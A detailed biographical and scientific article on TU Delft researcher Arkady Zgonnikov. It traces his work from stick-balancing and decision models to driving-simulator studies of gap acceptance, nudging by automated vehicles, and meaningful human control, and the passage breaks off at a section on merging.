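# Arkady Zgonnikov: from models of human decisions to human–AI interaction at TU Delft

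## Education, posts and present role

Arkady Zgonnikov is a cognitive scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where he studies how people make decisions around robots and automated vehicles. He trained in applied mathematics and computer science, and in much of his work he builds mathematical models of human behaviour, which he and his colleagues test in experiments. Since 2019 he has mostly studied drivers. He also helps run two research groups in Delft: the HERALD Lab, which works on AI for automated driving, and the Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which studies how people can stay in charge of autonomous systems and answerable for them.

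On his TU Delft staff page, *Dr. A. (Arkady) Zgonnikov*, he describes his main goal as finding ways to build systems that can do a great deal on their own "but at the same time remain under meaningful human control". He believes that theories from cognitive psychology and neuroscience will help engineers build systems that respond to human reasons and intentions. He came to human control of AI fairly late in his career. For most of the decade after his first degree, he worked on the narrower problem of how a person's decisions and movements unfold from moment to moment.

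### Saint Petersburg, Aizu and Galway

Zgonnikov graduated in applied mathematics from Saint Petersburg State University in 2009. His staff page lists the degree as an MSc, while Plaudit's *Endorsements by Arkady Zgonnikov*, a profile linked to his entry in the researcher registry ORCID, lists it as "Specialist". These are probably the same degree. The specialist degree was the traditional Russian university qualification, usually took five years, and is often translated by its holders as a master's when they are writing for readers abroad. This is an inference, as neither profile includes an explanation.

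He began his doctorate in 2011 and may have spent the two years before that in industry. A profile of him on The Org, a website that compiles staff charts, lists early jobs as a systems analyst and software developer, without dates. The profile is not a strong source, because it lists him as an assistant professor from June 2019, when by his own account he was still a postdoc.

Zgonnikov received his doctorate in computer science and engineering from the University of Aizu in Aizuwakamatsu, Japan, on 19 September 2014, with the thesis *Complex Dynamics of Human-Controlled Systems Caused by Uncertainty in Human Cognition*. His research was on intermittent control, which means making corrections in bursts, with pauses between them, instead of continuously. People balance a stick this way, and stick balancing became his main test case.

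The Japanese national library's record of the thesis lists no supervisor. The most likely candidate is Ihor Lubashevsky, a physicist at Aizu. According to the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), Lubashevsky held a government grant in mathematical physics at Aizu from 2012 to 2014, almost exactly the years of the doctorate, and Zgonnikov co-authored work under it. Another output of the grant was a long handbook chapter by Lubashevsky on "human fuzzy rationality" as a source of emergent phenomena, which is close to the theme of the thesis.

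Plaudit also lists an undated post as "Special Postdoctoral Researcher" at Aizu, which the biography on his staff page omits. The list runs from newest to oldest and places this post between his doctorate and his next job, in Ireland, so it would have been a short appointment, starting around the time of the degree in September 2014 and ending in 2015.

In 2015 he moved to the Department of Psychology at the National University of Ireland Galway as an Irish Research Council Postdoctoral Fellow. There he studied the response dynamics of decision making, or what happens from when a person starts to weigh two options until the choice is complete. Part of this work used mouse tracking, which treats the path of a computer cursor as a trace of the decision. He returned to Aizu in 2017 to study how decision making and movement influence each other.

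Evidence accumulation, a theory from this period, matters for nearly all his later work. According to this theory, a person gathers noisy information over time and decides when enough of it favours one option. For example, a driver waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car gets an imperfect impression of the car's distance and speed at each moment. Some impressions favour going and others favour waiting. The driver keeps something like a running tally and decides once it leans far enough towards one option.

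The theory is attractive because a single process predicts both which option a person will choose and how long the choice will take. If the evidence is weak, the tally climbs slowly and decisions take longer. If the person requires more evidence before committing, decisions also take longer, but errors become rarer. An experimenter can therefore test the model against choices and response times together, and it must predict both correctly to pass.

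In *Evidence accumulation account of human operators' decisions in intermittent control*, Zgonnikov applied the theory to stick balancing while he was still at Aizu. The paper examines when the person stops waiting and makes the next correction. A driver deciding when to turn faces a similar problem, since in both cases someone watches a changing situation and has to pick a moment to act.

### AiTech and the idea of meaningful human control

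Zgonnikov joined TU Delft in June 2019 as a postdoc on AiTech, a programme on human control of artificial intelligence that the university had launched in 2018. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, AiTech grew out of a request from Karel Luyben, then the university's rector. He asked two professors, the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and the philosopher of technology Jeroen van den Hoven, how Delft could contribute to a national research programme on the digital society. They went around the campus and found AI in drones, robots, nearly self-driving cars and decision-support software. Most of the researchers they questioned were enthusiastic about AI but not entirely sure how their systems reached decisions or what an input error would do.

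They responded by hiring eight postdocs for two years across four faculties (computer science, mechanical engineering, industrial design, and technology and policy). The university's executive board and the faculties each paid half of the €2 million budget. Each applicant had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, define it in measurable terms for a chosen case, and end in a technical application. Within those limits, the postdocs could choose their own direction. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with four or five examples in which the team had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into a technical system.

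Zgonnikov wrote in his TU Delft AiTech profile, *Arkady Zgonnikov*, that in his project he wanted to understand how human drivers make decisions during simple traffic interactions, and to use that understanding to improve coordination between drivers and autonomous vehicles.

The programme's unifying concept, meaningful human control, came from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed that such control requires two conditions, now known as tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person to properly understand the system and its moral stakes, so that responsibility for its behaviour leads back to someone able to bear it.

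Control in this sense is different from physically operating the car. Suppose a car slows down by itself outside a school. It passes on tracking because it responds to a reason that its driver, the town and the parents all share. If a car holds its lane perfectly but resists the steering wheel when the driver wants to give a cyclist more room, it is failing to respond to a good reason, even though the driver is holding the wheel. Tracing can fail separately. If the driver doesn't know when the car fails to detect motorcycles, and the manufacturer has disclaimed responsibility in the manual, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for a crash. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

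The tracking condition leaves open the hard question of whose reasons count when they conflict. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), including Zgonnikov, point out that control over an automated car may be spread among government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. Depending on its design, a car may respond more to the driver's immediate intentions or to the more distant aims of the other parties. For example, a car cannot fully satisfy both a driver who wants to speed and the road authority that set the limit.

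These conditions are hardest to meet in partially automated driving, the setting for much of Zgonnikov's work on them. The car steers and controls its own speed, but the human must supervise continuously and remains responsible. The engineering body SAE classifies this as Level 2 in its standard scheme, a level that includes most driving automation on sale. According to George and colleagues, drivers have to stay as attentive as before despite having much less to do, and people with little to do lose vigilance and react more slowly. The law still holds drivers accountable, which presupposes that they are attentive, even though the car's design makes them less so.

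It is less obvious how a model of decision making helps with any of this. An automated car can use an evidence-accumulation model to predict when an oncoming driver is likely to turn, but tracking requires the car to respond to reasons. A car could predict people's behaviour very well and use the predictions to push in front of them. Good models of drivers are therefore at most one part of meaningful human control, and somebody still has to decide what the car should do with the predictions.

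### David Abbink and Niek Beckers

Two of Zgonnikov's regular co-authors also came from AiTech. David Abbink, a member of the programme's core team, is professor of haptic human-robot interaction and heads the Delft Haptics Lab, according to TU Delft's *Prof.dr.ir. D.A. (David) Abbink*. Haptics concerns touch and force. In TU Delft's *Robot and humans have to understand each other*, Abbink describes a video he shows in lectures, of a man whose body gives him no feedback while he walks. The man stares at the ground and moves slowly and unsurely because he has to rely on sight, and bodily feedback is about ten times faster. Abbink thinks most machines put their users in a similar position. This is why he is interested in haptic shared control, in which driver and automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time and each can feel what the other is doing.

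Abbink's background in haptics and manual control, the study of how people steer and stabilise things by hand, overlaps with Zgonnikov's early work on stick balancing. In 2019 Abbink and the aerospace engineer Max Mulder won a best-paper award from the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society for a review of manual control.

Niek Beckers did his doctoral research in biomechanical engineering at the University of Twente under Herman van der Kooij. University of Twente's *Haptic human human interaction* describes his research on whether, and why, two people each learn a movement better when they exert forces on each other, directly or through an object, as when a therapist guides a patient's arm. In Delft he turned to vehicles and was an author of JOAN, a software framework for experiments on human and automated driving in virtual reality, which George and colleagues later used for their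 own simulator study. Beckers seems to have left academia since. The Org's *Niek Beckers* lists him as leading robotics work at the software company Cognite, but the profile contradicts itself about where he took his doctorate and is not a reliable source for dates.

The three men are co-authors of two papers. *Meaningful human control*, by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), is the programme's joint statement on its central concept and proposes four properties that designers can work towards. It has thirteen authors from all four faculties, and Beckers and Zgonnikov are among the five who share first authorship. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, by Zgonnikov, Beckers, Ashwin George, Abbink and Catholijn Jonker, combines an experiment with a cognitive model. It is cited in *In the driver's mind* (2024), a study of how people decide to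 overtake when an automated vehicle is approaching.

Of the two, only Abbink has published a good deal more with Zgonnikov. They wrote about left turns across traffic, and with Olger Siebinga they developed a model of how two drivers decide who goes first when their lanes merge. They also worked with Klaas Koerten to study whether haptic shared control could dissolve phantom traffic jams, which form without an accident or a bottleneck. TU Delft's research portal includes software and three datasets from the merging work that Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink released between October 2021 and December 2023.

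### The HERALD Lab, the Centre and his position in 2026

In November 2020 Zgonnikov became a tenure-track assistant professor of human-robot interaction in Delft's Department of Cognitive Robotics. A tenure-track appointment becomes permanent only after a successful review.

He directs the HERALD Lab (Human-aware Robust AI for Automated Driving) with Luca Laurenti, a colleague in the Faculty of Mechanical Engineering. The lab is part of the university's wider AI initiative and works on AI-based driving systems that can interact safely with people. TU Delft's undated *HERALD Lab* page lists five PhD candidates, including George, lead author of the 2026 simulator study, and Julian Schumann. Schumann has worked with Zgonnikov and the roboticist Jens Kober on comparing models that predict gap acceptance, a driver's decision about whether a gap in traffic is large enough to turn, merge or overtake.

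The Centre for Meaningful Human Control covers much more than cars. It opened on 1 October 2024 at an event that also marked the release of a research handbook on the subject and drew around 100 researchers and practitioners. TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) names Abbink, Zgonnikov and the computer scientist Luciano Cavalcante Siebert as co-directors. The day's programme, in AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), instead lists Abbink as scientific director and the other two as co-directors. Zgonnikov opened the afternoon session, whose speakers came from the European Parliament, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch vehicle authority and universities.

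The Centre took over the expertise of AiTech and of a separate project on automated driving, which ran from 2017 to 2021 with funding from the Dutch research council NWO. Its working definition of the problem is more practical than the philosophers' definition. According to TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control Center*, autonomous systems may act too fast, or on data too complex to follow, for anyone to be clearly responsible when they go wrong. The remedy is to design them so that the relevant people, including bystanders and policy makers as well as users, have enough knowledge and time to influence them and a suitable share of the responsibility.

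The lab and the Centre share many people. The 2026 simulator study has eight authors, who all list the Centre as their first affiliation. Five of them also belong to the HERALD team or its associated faculty.

That study, from May 2026, is also the latest dated evidence of Zgonnikov's position. It lists him at the Centre and in the Department of Cognitive Robotics but gives no job title. The best source for his rank is his staff page, which is undated. The page lists publications up to 2024, and the latest post on it is the tenure-track assistant professorship he took up in November 2020.

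## Early models and laboratory experiments on control and choice

### Balancing a virtual stick

As a doctoral student in Aizu, Zgonnikov worked with Ihor Lubashevsky on what makes a person step in when something is slowly going wrong. In *New Emergence Mechanism Caused by Human Fuzzy Rationality*, Lubashevsky, Zgonnikov and Parfenov (2013) argued that an operator cannot tell a perfect state from a nearly perfect one, so treats a region around the target as good enough. They called this region a dynamical trap, because the system lingers there while the operator does nothing. The idea came partly from Lubashevsky's earlier work on how drivers follow the car in front. The paper contains simulations but no new experiment with people.

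The main experiment followed a year later. In *To react or not to react?*, Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014) asked ten volunteers to keep a stick upright on a computer screen. The stick stood on a cart, which the volunteers moved sideways with a mouse. Each person did three five-minute trials with a slow stick and three with a fast one.

The stick was overdamped, so it fell as if through thick syrup and had no momentum. Near the upright position, its tilt θ changed at the rate θ/τ − υ/l, where υ is the speed of the cart, l is the stick's length and τ sets how quickly it falls (0.3 for the fast stick, 0.7 for the slow one). If the cart stood still, the tilt grew exponentially. A person balancing a real stick also has to allow for how fast it is already moving, but here the tilt alone described the stick's state. The researchers could therefore tell what the person was reacting to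 from the tilt at the moment the hand began to move.

Most models of intermittent control at the time assumed that people ignore an error while it is small, usually because they can't perceive it, and act once it exceeds a fixed threshold. If so, the tilts at which corrections begin, which the researchers call action points, should cluster around that threshold. A little noise in perception would spread them into a bell curve centred on it.

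The frequency of the volunteers' action points fell off exponentially as the tilt increased, so corrections that began at large tilts were much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The tilt roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails on both sides. After rescaling, this distribution had a similar shape for all ten people, although their skill varied widely. One volunteer never let the fast stick fall, while two kept it up for less than ten seconds on average. Nine of the ten held the mouse still for between 22% and 42% of the time.

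Zgonnikov and his colleagues concluded that the start of a correction is itself random. They also argued that the randomness doesn't come from poor eyesight. The five best balancers rarely reacted when the stick was almost upright, while the five weakest reacted to any tilt they noticed. This suggested that skilled people see small errors but don't correct them.

The evidence against a single fixed trigger is good, but the argument about eyesight is less convincing. The researchers measured each tilt in units of the person's own typical tilt, which was about 1.7 times larger in the weaker group. A blind spot of the same absolute size would therefore look narrower in that group's data and could disappear. The researchers also left reaction time out of the model on the grounds that a short delay makes little difference, but if τ is in seconds, a delay of 0.2 seconds would nearly double the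 tilt of the fast stick before the hand moved. Delays that varied between corrections would lengthen the tail of the action points even if people decided to act at a fixed threshold, but they would not explain the many corrections that began when the stick was almost upright.

### The double-well model

In a conference paper with the same main title, *To react or not to react?*, Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and Kanemoto (2014) proposed a model of how a person switches from waiting to acting. The model separates how to react from when to react. How the person reacts depends on the stick's angle: the further it has tipped, the harder the person pushes the cart. When the person reacts depends on their state of mind, described by a quantity here called s. It is 0 when the person is waiting and 1 when they are acting.

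The model treats s like a marble on a surface with two wells, one at "wait" and one at "act", separated by a ridge at a point a. The slope of the surface at any s is s(s − 1)(s − a). The stick's tilt, θ, moves the ridge according to a = θ₀²/(θ₀² + θ²), where θ₀ is a constant.

When the stick is nearly upright, a is close to 1. The ridge lies right beside the "act" well, which is so shallow that the marble can't stay there, so the person waits. As the stick tips over, a falls and the ridge slides towards "wait", making the "wait" well shallower and the "act" well deeper. Random noise shakes the marble throughout and eventually pushes it over the ridge, and the person makes a correction. The correction brings the stick back towards upright, the surface returns to its earlier shape, and the marble rolls back to "wait".

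The constant θ₀ is the tilt at which the two wells are equally deep. It is not a threshold, because the person may act at a much smaller or larger tilt. The "wait" well shrinks as the tilt grows but never quite vanishes, so without noise a marble resting at the bottom would stay there until the stick fell.

In simulations, the model's distributions of tilt and speed closely matched those of the ten volunteers. The match is only in the shape of the curves, because the simulated stick fell ten times more slowly than the volunteers' fast stick. The model also always pushes the stick past upright, whereas people often stop short of it. The conference paper described its analysis as preliminary, and *Bistable dynamics of control activation in human intermittent control* (Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky, 2014) followed with a fuller set of simulations.

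Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2017), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in the model of human virtual stick balancing*, showed that the model could reproduce action points from two separate experiments. They also found that a slight change in the amount of noise made its behaviour jump from one pattern to another. They interpreted the two patterns as two modes of human control, but left their physiological basis to future work. More generally, the double-well model gives a good description of the switching, but its wells and noise do not correspond to anything known in the brain.

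### Corrections as decisions

In 2018 Zgonnikov and Gustav Markkula, of the Institute for Transport Studies in Leeds, used evidence accumulation to model when a person corrects a tilt. In their model, evidence for acting builds up during each pause between corrections, at a rate equal to the current tilt plus noise. The person moves when the total reaches a boundary.

According to the equations, without noise, the evidence at any moment equals how much the tilt has grown since the pause began. The person would therefore act when the stick had tipped a fixed distance beyond where the last correction left it, which makes the starting tilt very important. To test the model, Zgonnikov and Markkula simulated 1,000 pauses for each combination of noise and boundary. No combination reproduced the volunteers' action points when every pause began at the same tilt, but the model fitted well over a range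 of settings when they drew the starting tilts at random from the volunteers' own data.

The second result is weaker support for the model than it seems, because part of the shape the model had to reproduce was already in its input. The volunteers' starting tilts followed an exponential distribution, although a narrower one than the action points. The simulations also covered only isolated pauses, so they don't show that the model could keep a stick upright.

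The double-well model had already matched the same data, and Zgonnikov and Markkula suggested that the two models might be equivalent under some conditions. The fit therefore gives little reason to prefer one to the other. Evidence accumulation is more useful because it connects control to research on choice. Psychologists had applied it to simple perceptual choices, and neuroscientists had recorded brain activity in monkeys that seems to build up in the same way before a choice. If it also explains when a hand starts to move, then correcting an error and choosing between two options may depend on the same kind of process. Earlier accumulation models had reproduced drivers' steering corrections within a lane, but had not been checked against action points.

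### Mouse tracking and decision landscapes

Zgonnikov's balancing studies looked for a decision within a movement, whereas in Galway he used mouse tracking to study the movements people make while deciding. In a typical experiment, the participant starts at the bottom of the screen and moves the cursor to one of two options in the top corners. A straight path suggests an easy choice. If the path bends towards the other corner, researchers infer that the rejected option attracted the person for a while. They usually reduce each path to a few numbers, such as the response time and the maximum deviation from a straight line.

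This discards most of the recording. In *Decision landscapes* (2017), Zgonnikov, Aleni and colleagues proposed keeping more of it by fitting a surface to the paths. Their co-author Denis O'Hora, a psychologist in Galway, had already drawn such surfaces from cursor data with other colleagues in *Local dynamics in decision making* (2013), but that method needed about 100 paths to give a reliable picture, while the new one works with a single path.

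The researchers first rescale the paths so that they all begin at the same point and each ends in one of two corners. They then cut off the idle time at each end, resample each path to 101 points and calculate the cursor's velocity along it. They assume that the cursor moves like a marble rolling downhill, with a velocity proportional to the slope beneath it. The surface starts as a standard shape with a valley at each option, and a computer adjusts it until the velocities it implies match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Of the four adjustable numbers in the paper's version, one sets the overall pace, one sets how strongly the surface favours one side, and two refine the shape.

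They tried the method on existing data from a learning task in which people chose between abstract symbols worth different numbers of points. Faster movements gave steeper valleys. When one participant's path swung towards the low-value symbol before ending at the better one, a second valley appeared at the rejected symbol. Another participant's surface changed from two valleys to one as the person learned to ignore the low-value symbols. Two other participants chose the better symbol about equally often (65% and 70% of the time) but had different surfaces, because one wavered more on the way to the low-value symbol.

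These illustrations come from a few participants and don't explain how anyone decides. As acknowledged in the paper, the surface has a valley at each option because the task requires people to end up at one of them. The surface looks like the double-well model used for stick balancing, but that model was a theory of why people act when they do, while the surface summarises how a cursor moved.

### Effort and changes of mind

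Most theories of choice treat movement as a way of reporting a decision already made. Supporters of embodied cognition regard movement as part of thinking. If they are right, making every option equally harder to reach might change what people choose.

Zgonnikov, Atiya and colleagues tested this in *Beyond reach* (2019), a registered report, meaning that they committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 74 people in Aizu and analysed data from 54, after excluding 14 with extreme preferences and six with too much unusable data. Each person made 47 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as 800 yen today or 1,600 yen in a week, once with a mouse and once by walking to one of two monitors. The money was hypothetical. The researchers expected people to choose the immediate sum more often when walking, reasoning that people are drawn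 to it first and that turning round halfway across a room takes more effort than redirecting a cursor.

The walking paths reflected the decision. There was overwhelming evidence that as the delayed sum became more attractive, people walked to it faster and more directly, and walked to the immediate sum more slowly and on a more curved path. But the extra effort did not change what people chose. The data were about 11 times more likely if the task made no difference to their choices than if it did.

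This result is weaker evidence against embodied cognition than it first appears. Walkers changed their minds in 1% of trials, compared with 9% for mouse users. However, the mouse users' changes went almost equally in both directions, so preventing them could not have shifted the overall balance towards the immediate sum. The experiment did not really test what happens when most changes of mind go one way. Walking also took longer than using the mouse (4.8 seconds against 2.8), so effort was not the only difference between the tasks.

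The next study was mainly about changes of mind. The standard explanation is that the brain is still processing evidence when the hand starts moving. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, describes an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots disappeared when the movement began, but some people still reversed direction, usually from the wrong answer to the right one. They seemed to be using information they had seen just before moving but had not yet processed.

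Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, examined whether people also change their minds when this late information has run out. They showed moving dots for 0.8 seconds and told participants to answer only after the dots disappeared. They recruited 13 people in Galway and Dresden and analysed data from 11, each of whom did 2,400 trials. People changed their minds in about 3% of trials. By the researchers' count, 72% of these reversals came more than 0.45 seconds after the dots disappeared, probably too late for leftover information to explain them. Changes of mind were also more common after a slow first response, whereas earlier studies had linked them to fast ones.

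The researchers explained this with a model of a brain circuit. Two groups of neurons, one for "left" and one for "right", suppress each other until one dominates. A third group tracks how uncertain the decision is and excites both of the others. In a difficult trial, this extra excitation prolongs the competition, which delays the first response and sometimes allows the losing group to recover. The model reproduced the main pattern but produced changes of mind only after slow responses, while people occasionally made them after fast ones. The experiment also did not measure uncertainty, since nobody asked the participants how confident they were. Another slight weakness is that the two excluded participants were the ones who changed their minds most often, in 9% and 13% of trials.

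People may change their minds in more than one way, and the older explanation still works when they can keep looking at the stimulus. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), the stimulus stayed on the screen after the first response, and a model in which evidence kept accumulating after that response could predict when people would change their minds.

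### What a cursor path reveals

Changes of mind are also a problem for mouse tracking, which assumes that a preference develops gradually and that the hand follows it. *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, a 2025 tutorial, calls this the traditional view and cites decision landscapes as an example. But the average path can also curve when most people go straight to their choice and a few go to the wrong corner first and then cross over, even though hardly anyone followed a curved path.

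*Lost to translation* (2019) argues that such crossings reflect two separate responses, one after the other, and so can't show continuous competition between the options. A later reanalysis of 12 experiments, *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* (2024), found that a small share of trials with movements in several steps produced much of the systematic variation in the paths' shape.

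Zgonnikov's own data partly support the critics. In *Beyond reach*, the curvature of the mouse paths seemed to reflect how attractive the options were. When Zgonnikov and colleagues removed the 9% of trials with changes of mind, the evidence was strongly against this link, but it became moderately favourable again when they adjusted the measure of value to each person's preferences. The effects on response times and walking paths held in every version of the analysis. The decision clearly influences the movement, but the curvature of a cursor's path is a less reliable sign of it than response time. Decision landscapes have a similar weakness, because Zgonnikov and colleagues assumed smooth paths and acknowledged that their method could not handle abrupt reversals.

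### From laboratory tasks to everyday action

These tasks give researchers unusually precise control over timing. They know when the evidence appeared, when it vanished and, to within a few hundredths of a second, when the hand moved. This precision comes from leaving out things that matter in other tasks, such as momentum. Because a real stick has momentum, a person balancing it has to cope with reaction delays and predict where the stick is going. Models of this harder task often still use thresholds. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, a 2023 study of 31 people, both of the models compared switch control on and off at threshold values.

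Zgonnikov and Markkula noted that even in this simple task, changing the visual cue could drastically alter the action points, and their model did not yet explain why. They expected that more complex tasks would require searching carefully for what people treat as the error. The volunteers in Aizu had only the tilt of a stick to watch, but a driver waiting to turn has several cues, so a model of the driver's decision has to specify which of them count as evidence.

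## Driving-simulator experiments and models of drivers' decisions

Researchers who study gap acceptance have traditionally recorded which gaps in traffic drivers take and fitted a statistical formula to their choices. The formula gives the probability that a driver will go, but not how long the decision takes or what happens if the gap changes while the driver is deciding. Zgonnikov models the decision as a process of accumulating evidence over time, as he and Markkula had done for stick balancing.

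### Turning left across traffic

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2022), Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula tested this approach on left turns. Sixteen people aged 22 to 34 drove through a virtual city using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a 65-inch screen. Spoken directions guided each driver through 120 left turns. Drivers had to stop at every junction, and as they stopped, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arrival. They could turn in front of it or let it pass.

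On a real road, a car that is further away usually takes longer to arrive. The researchers separated distance from time-to-arrival by varying the car's speed from 54 km/h (90 metres away, 6 seconds from arrival) to an unlikely 135 km/h (150 metres away, 4 seconds from arrival).

Drivers went in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed. They were more likely to go when the car was further away and when it would take longer to arrive. The effect of distance is a little worrying because, at a given time-to-arrival, a more distant car is moving faster and leaves the driver no extra time to turn.

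The researchers also measured how long drivers took to press the accelerator after the car appeared. This response time rose with time-to-arrival, but distance had no detectable effect on it. The researchers could measure it only for drivers who went, because drivers who decided to wait did nothing visible.

The rise was unexpected. Six seconds is better evidence for going than four, and stronger evidence should have made drivers decide sooner.

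### The drift-diffusion model

Zgonnikov and his colleagues explained this with a modified drift-diffusion model, the standard mathematical form of evidence accumulation. The driver's running tally of evidence, x, changes according to

dx = α(TTA + βd − θ)dt + dW

Here TTA is the time-to-arrival, d is the distance, and β sets the weight of distance relative to time. The constant θ is the critical gap, above which the tally drifts towards "go" and below which it drifts towards "stay". α sets how strongly the evidence pushes the tally, and dW is random noise.

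Suppose, with invented values, that β is 0.02 seconds per metre and θ is 7 seconds. For a car 120 metres and 6 seconds away, the sum is 6 + 0.02 × 120 = 8.4. This is above the critical gap, θ, so the evidence drifts towards "go". One second later the car is 100 metres and 5 seconds away, the sum is 7.0 and the drift is zero. After another second the sum is 5.6 and the evidence drifts towards "stay". Without noise, the accumulated evidence would peak after one second and then fall, so a driver who had not decided by then would become less and less likely to go.

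The driver decides when the tally reaches one of two boundaries, at plus or minus b₀/(1 + e^(−k(TTA − τ))), which move closer together as the car approaches. If τ is 5 seconds and k is 1 per second (also invented), each boundary is at 73% of its maximum height when the car is 6 seconds away, 50% at 5 seconds and 27% at 4. The model produces slower responses to longer gaps because drivers need more evidence to decide when the car is further away in time.

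Two simpler versions with fixed boundaries matched the drivers' choices equally well but did not reproduce the rise in response time, so the choices alone could not have distinguished the three models.

To check for overfitting, the researchers predicted each of the nine combinations of distance and time in turn, using a model fitted to the other eight. Most predictions were close, and the worst was for response times to the 135 km/h car. This is a fair test of whether the model can handle a new gap, although the new gaps were similar to those used for fitting. It doesn't show that the model can predict a new driver, because the data were averages over the same 16 people. Even when the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, it described one of them poorly.

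### Nudging a driver's decision

An automated car that can predict when people will turn might also be able to influence them. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested this idea with 19 drivers aged 22 to 28. A truck blocked each driver's view of the junction. When the truck drove off, the driver saw an oncoming car with empty seats, 80 metres away and 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from arrival. The drivers knew the car was supposed to be fully automated.

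In some trials the car kept a constant speed. In others it gave a "nudge", braking for one second, which slowed it by 4 m/s, and then accelerating back to its original speed. The researchers also tried the reverse nudge, accelerating first and then braking, and two seconds of braking or acceleration.

The odds that a driver would turn rose by about two-thirds with the braking nudge, while the reverse nudge had no detectable effect. Two seconds of braking raised the odds about four and a half times, but drivers took longer to go and often pressed a button to report that the car's behaviour was confusing or strange.

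The nudge changed the apparent gap much more than the real one. When the faster car finished braking, its time-to-arrival was about 4.3 seconds, compared with 3.3 if it had kept its speed. A driver who took the braking as an offer to give way would have been wrong, because the car then accelerated again and ended up only 4 metres, or less than a quarter of a second, behind where it would otherwise have been.

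Zgonnikov and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and did not recommend that automated cars use such nudges, which they noted passengers might dislike. For meaningful human control, it matters whether a nudge helps a driver make a good decision or merely makes one decision more likely. The experiment measured only the second effect.

The researchers compared eight versions of the drift-diffusion model. The best version had fixed boundaries, which contradicted the 2022 study. Its tally started about two-thirds of the way towards "go". In this version, the evidence favoured staying when the car appeared, even at 5.5 seconds, so drivers went early because of this head start and noise. The researchers fitted the model without the nudge trials, and it still predicted the main effects of the nudges.

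They suggested two reasons for the disagreement about boundaries. The new experiment used a shorter distance, and it measured how long drivers took to decide to stay by asking them to press a button. The 2022 paper had avoided using a button because pressing one is less automatic than pressing the accelerator and could add a delay. The 2024 model assumes that perception and movement take the same time in both responses, so part of the apparent bias towards "go" may come from the time spent pressing the button. But the model was also fitted without the 30% of "go" trials in which drivers had a foot on the accelerator before they saw the car, and these drivers may have been the most biased.

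### Overtaking and the missing effect

Unlike a driver turning left, a driver who is overtaking is already moving fast. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, used data from an earlier simulator study to show that a model could include the driver's own speed as a bias. The faster the driver is going at the start, the closer the model's tally of evidence begins to "overtake".

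The same three researchers then ran their own experiment, *In the driver's mind*, with 30 people aged 18 to 35. Each drove on a rural road behind a car that slowed to 45 km/h. When they pulled out to look, an oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 metres away and 6 or 10 seconds from meeting them. It either kept its speed or braked at one of two strengths for two seconds and then regained its speed.

The same program controlled the oncoming car in both sessions. In one session, the drivers believed the car was automated. In the other, they believed an experimenter sitting nearby was driving it, although his steering wheel was not connected to anything.

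Across 3,438 decisions, people overtook more often when the distance or time-to-arrival was greater and when they were going faster themselves. Neither the braking nor the supposed driver had a detectable effect. The estimates for braking were precise enough to make an effect as large as the one in the left-turn study very unlikely. The result for the supposed driver is narrower, because people knew throughout each session which kind of car to expect and the researchers had told them nothing about how automated cars behave. Participants in two earlier studies were given such information, and they accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars.

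The braking was strong enough to matter, since the stronger version slowed the car by 10 m/s, compared with 4 m/s in the left-turn study. The preprint of *In the driver's mind* suggests that drivers could not see the change from so far away, or that the simulator's screen was not sharp enough to show it.

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. Drivers judge an approaching car's speed partly from how fast its image grows. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, assume that people cannot detect growth slower than about 0.002 radians per second. The image of a car 1.72 metres wide would have grown at 0.004 to 0.005 radians per second when the car appeared in the left-turn study, but at only about 0.001 in the overtaking study. Time-to-arrival still affected drivers' choices in the overtaking study,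 so they had some sense of the car's speed, but they may have noticed it only as the car came closer.

The best-performing overtaking model again had fixed boundaries, with a starting point that depended on the driver's speed. It reproduced the finding that braking had no effect, probably because its drift depends much more on distance than on time-to-arrival. In the preprint, the fitted weight on distance, β, is 0.52, so a distance of 240 metres adds about 125 to the sum that determines the drift, while a time-to-arrival of 6 seconds adds only 6. Braking changes the time-to-arrival considerably but the distance by only about 10 metres, so the drift hardly changes.

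In the left-turn nudging study, β was 0.005, so a distance of 80 metres added 0.4 and a time of 4.5 seconds added 4.5. Probably neither experiment measured the balance between distance and time very well, so the fitted values are weak evidence that drivers judge almost entirely by distance when they overtake and almost entirely by time when they turn left. In the nudging study, every car started 80 metres away, so the data contained little information about the effect of distance. The equation has worked for both manoeuvres, but only after researchers fitted it to each one separately, and an automated car could not safely use the values from one for the other.

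The samples and test conditions also limit the findings. The three experiments had 16, 19 and 30 drivers, none older than 35. The drivers faced a single screen, could not get hurt, and made the same kind of decision more than a hundred times. In the overtaking study, people became more cautious as each session went on, so their average behaviour may differ from what they would do if they faced the situation only once.

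### Merging

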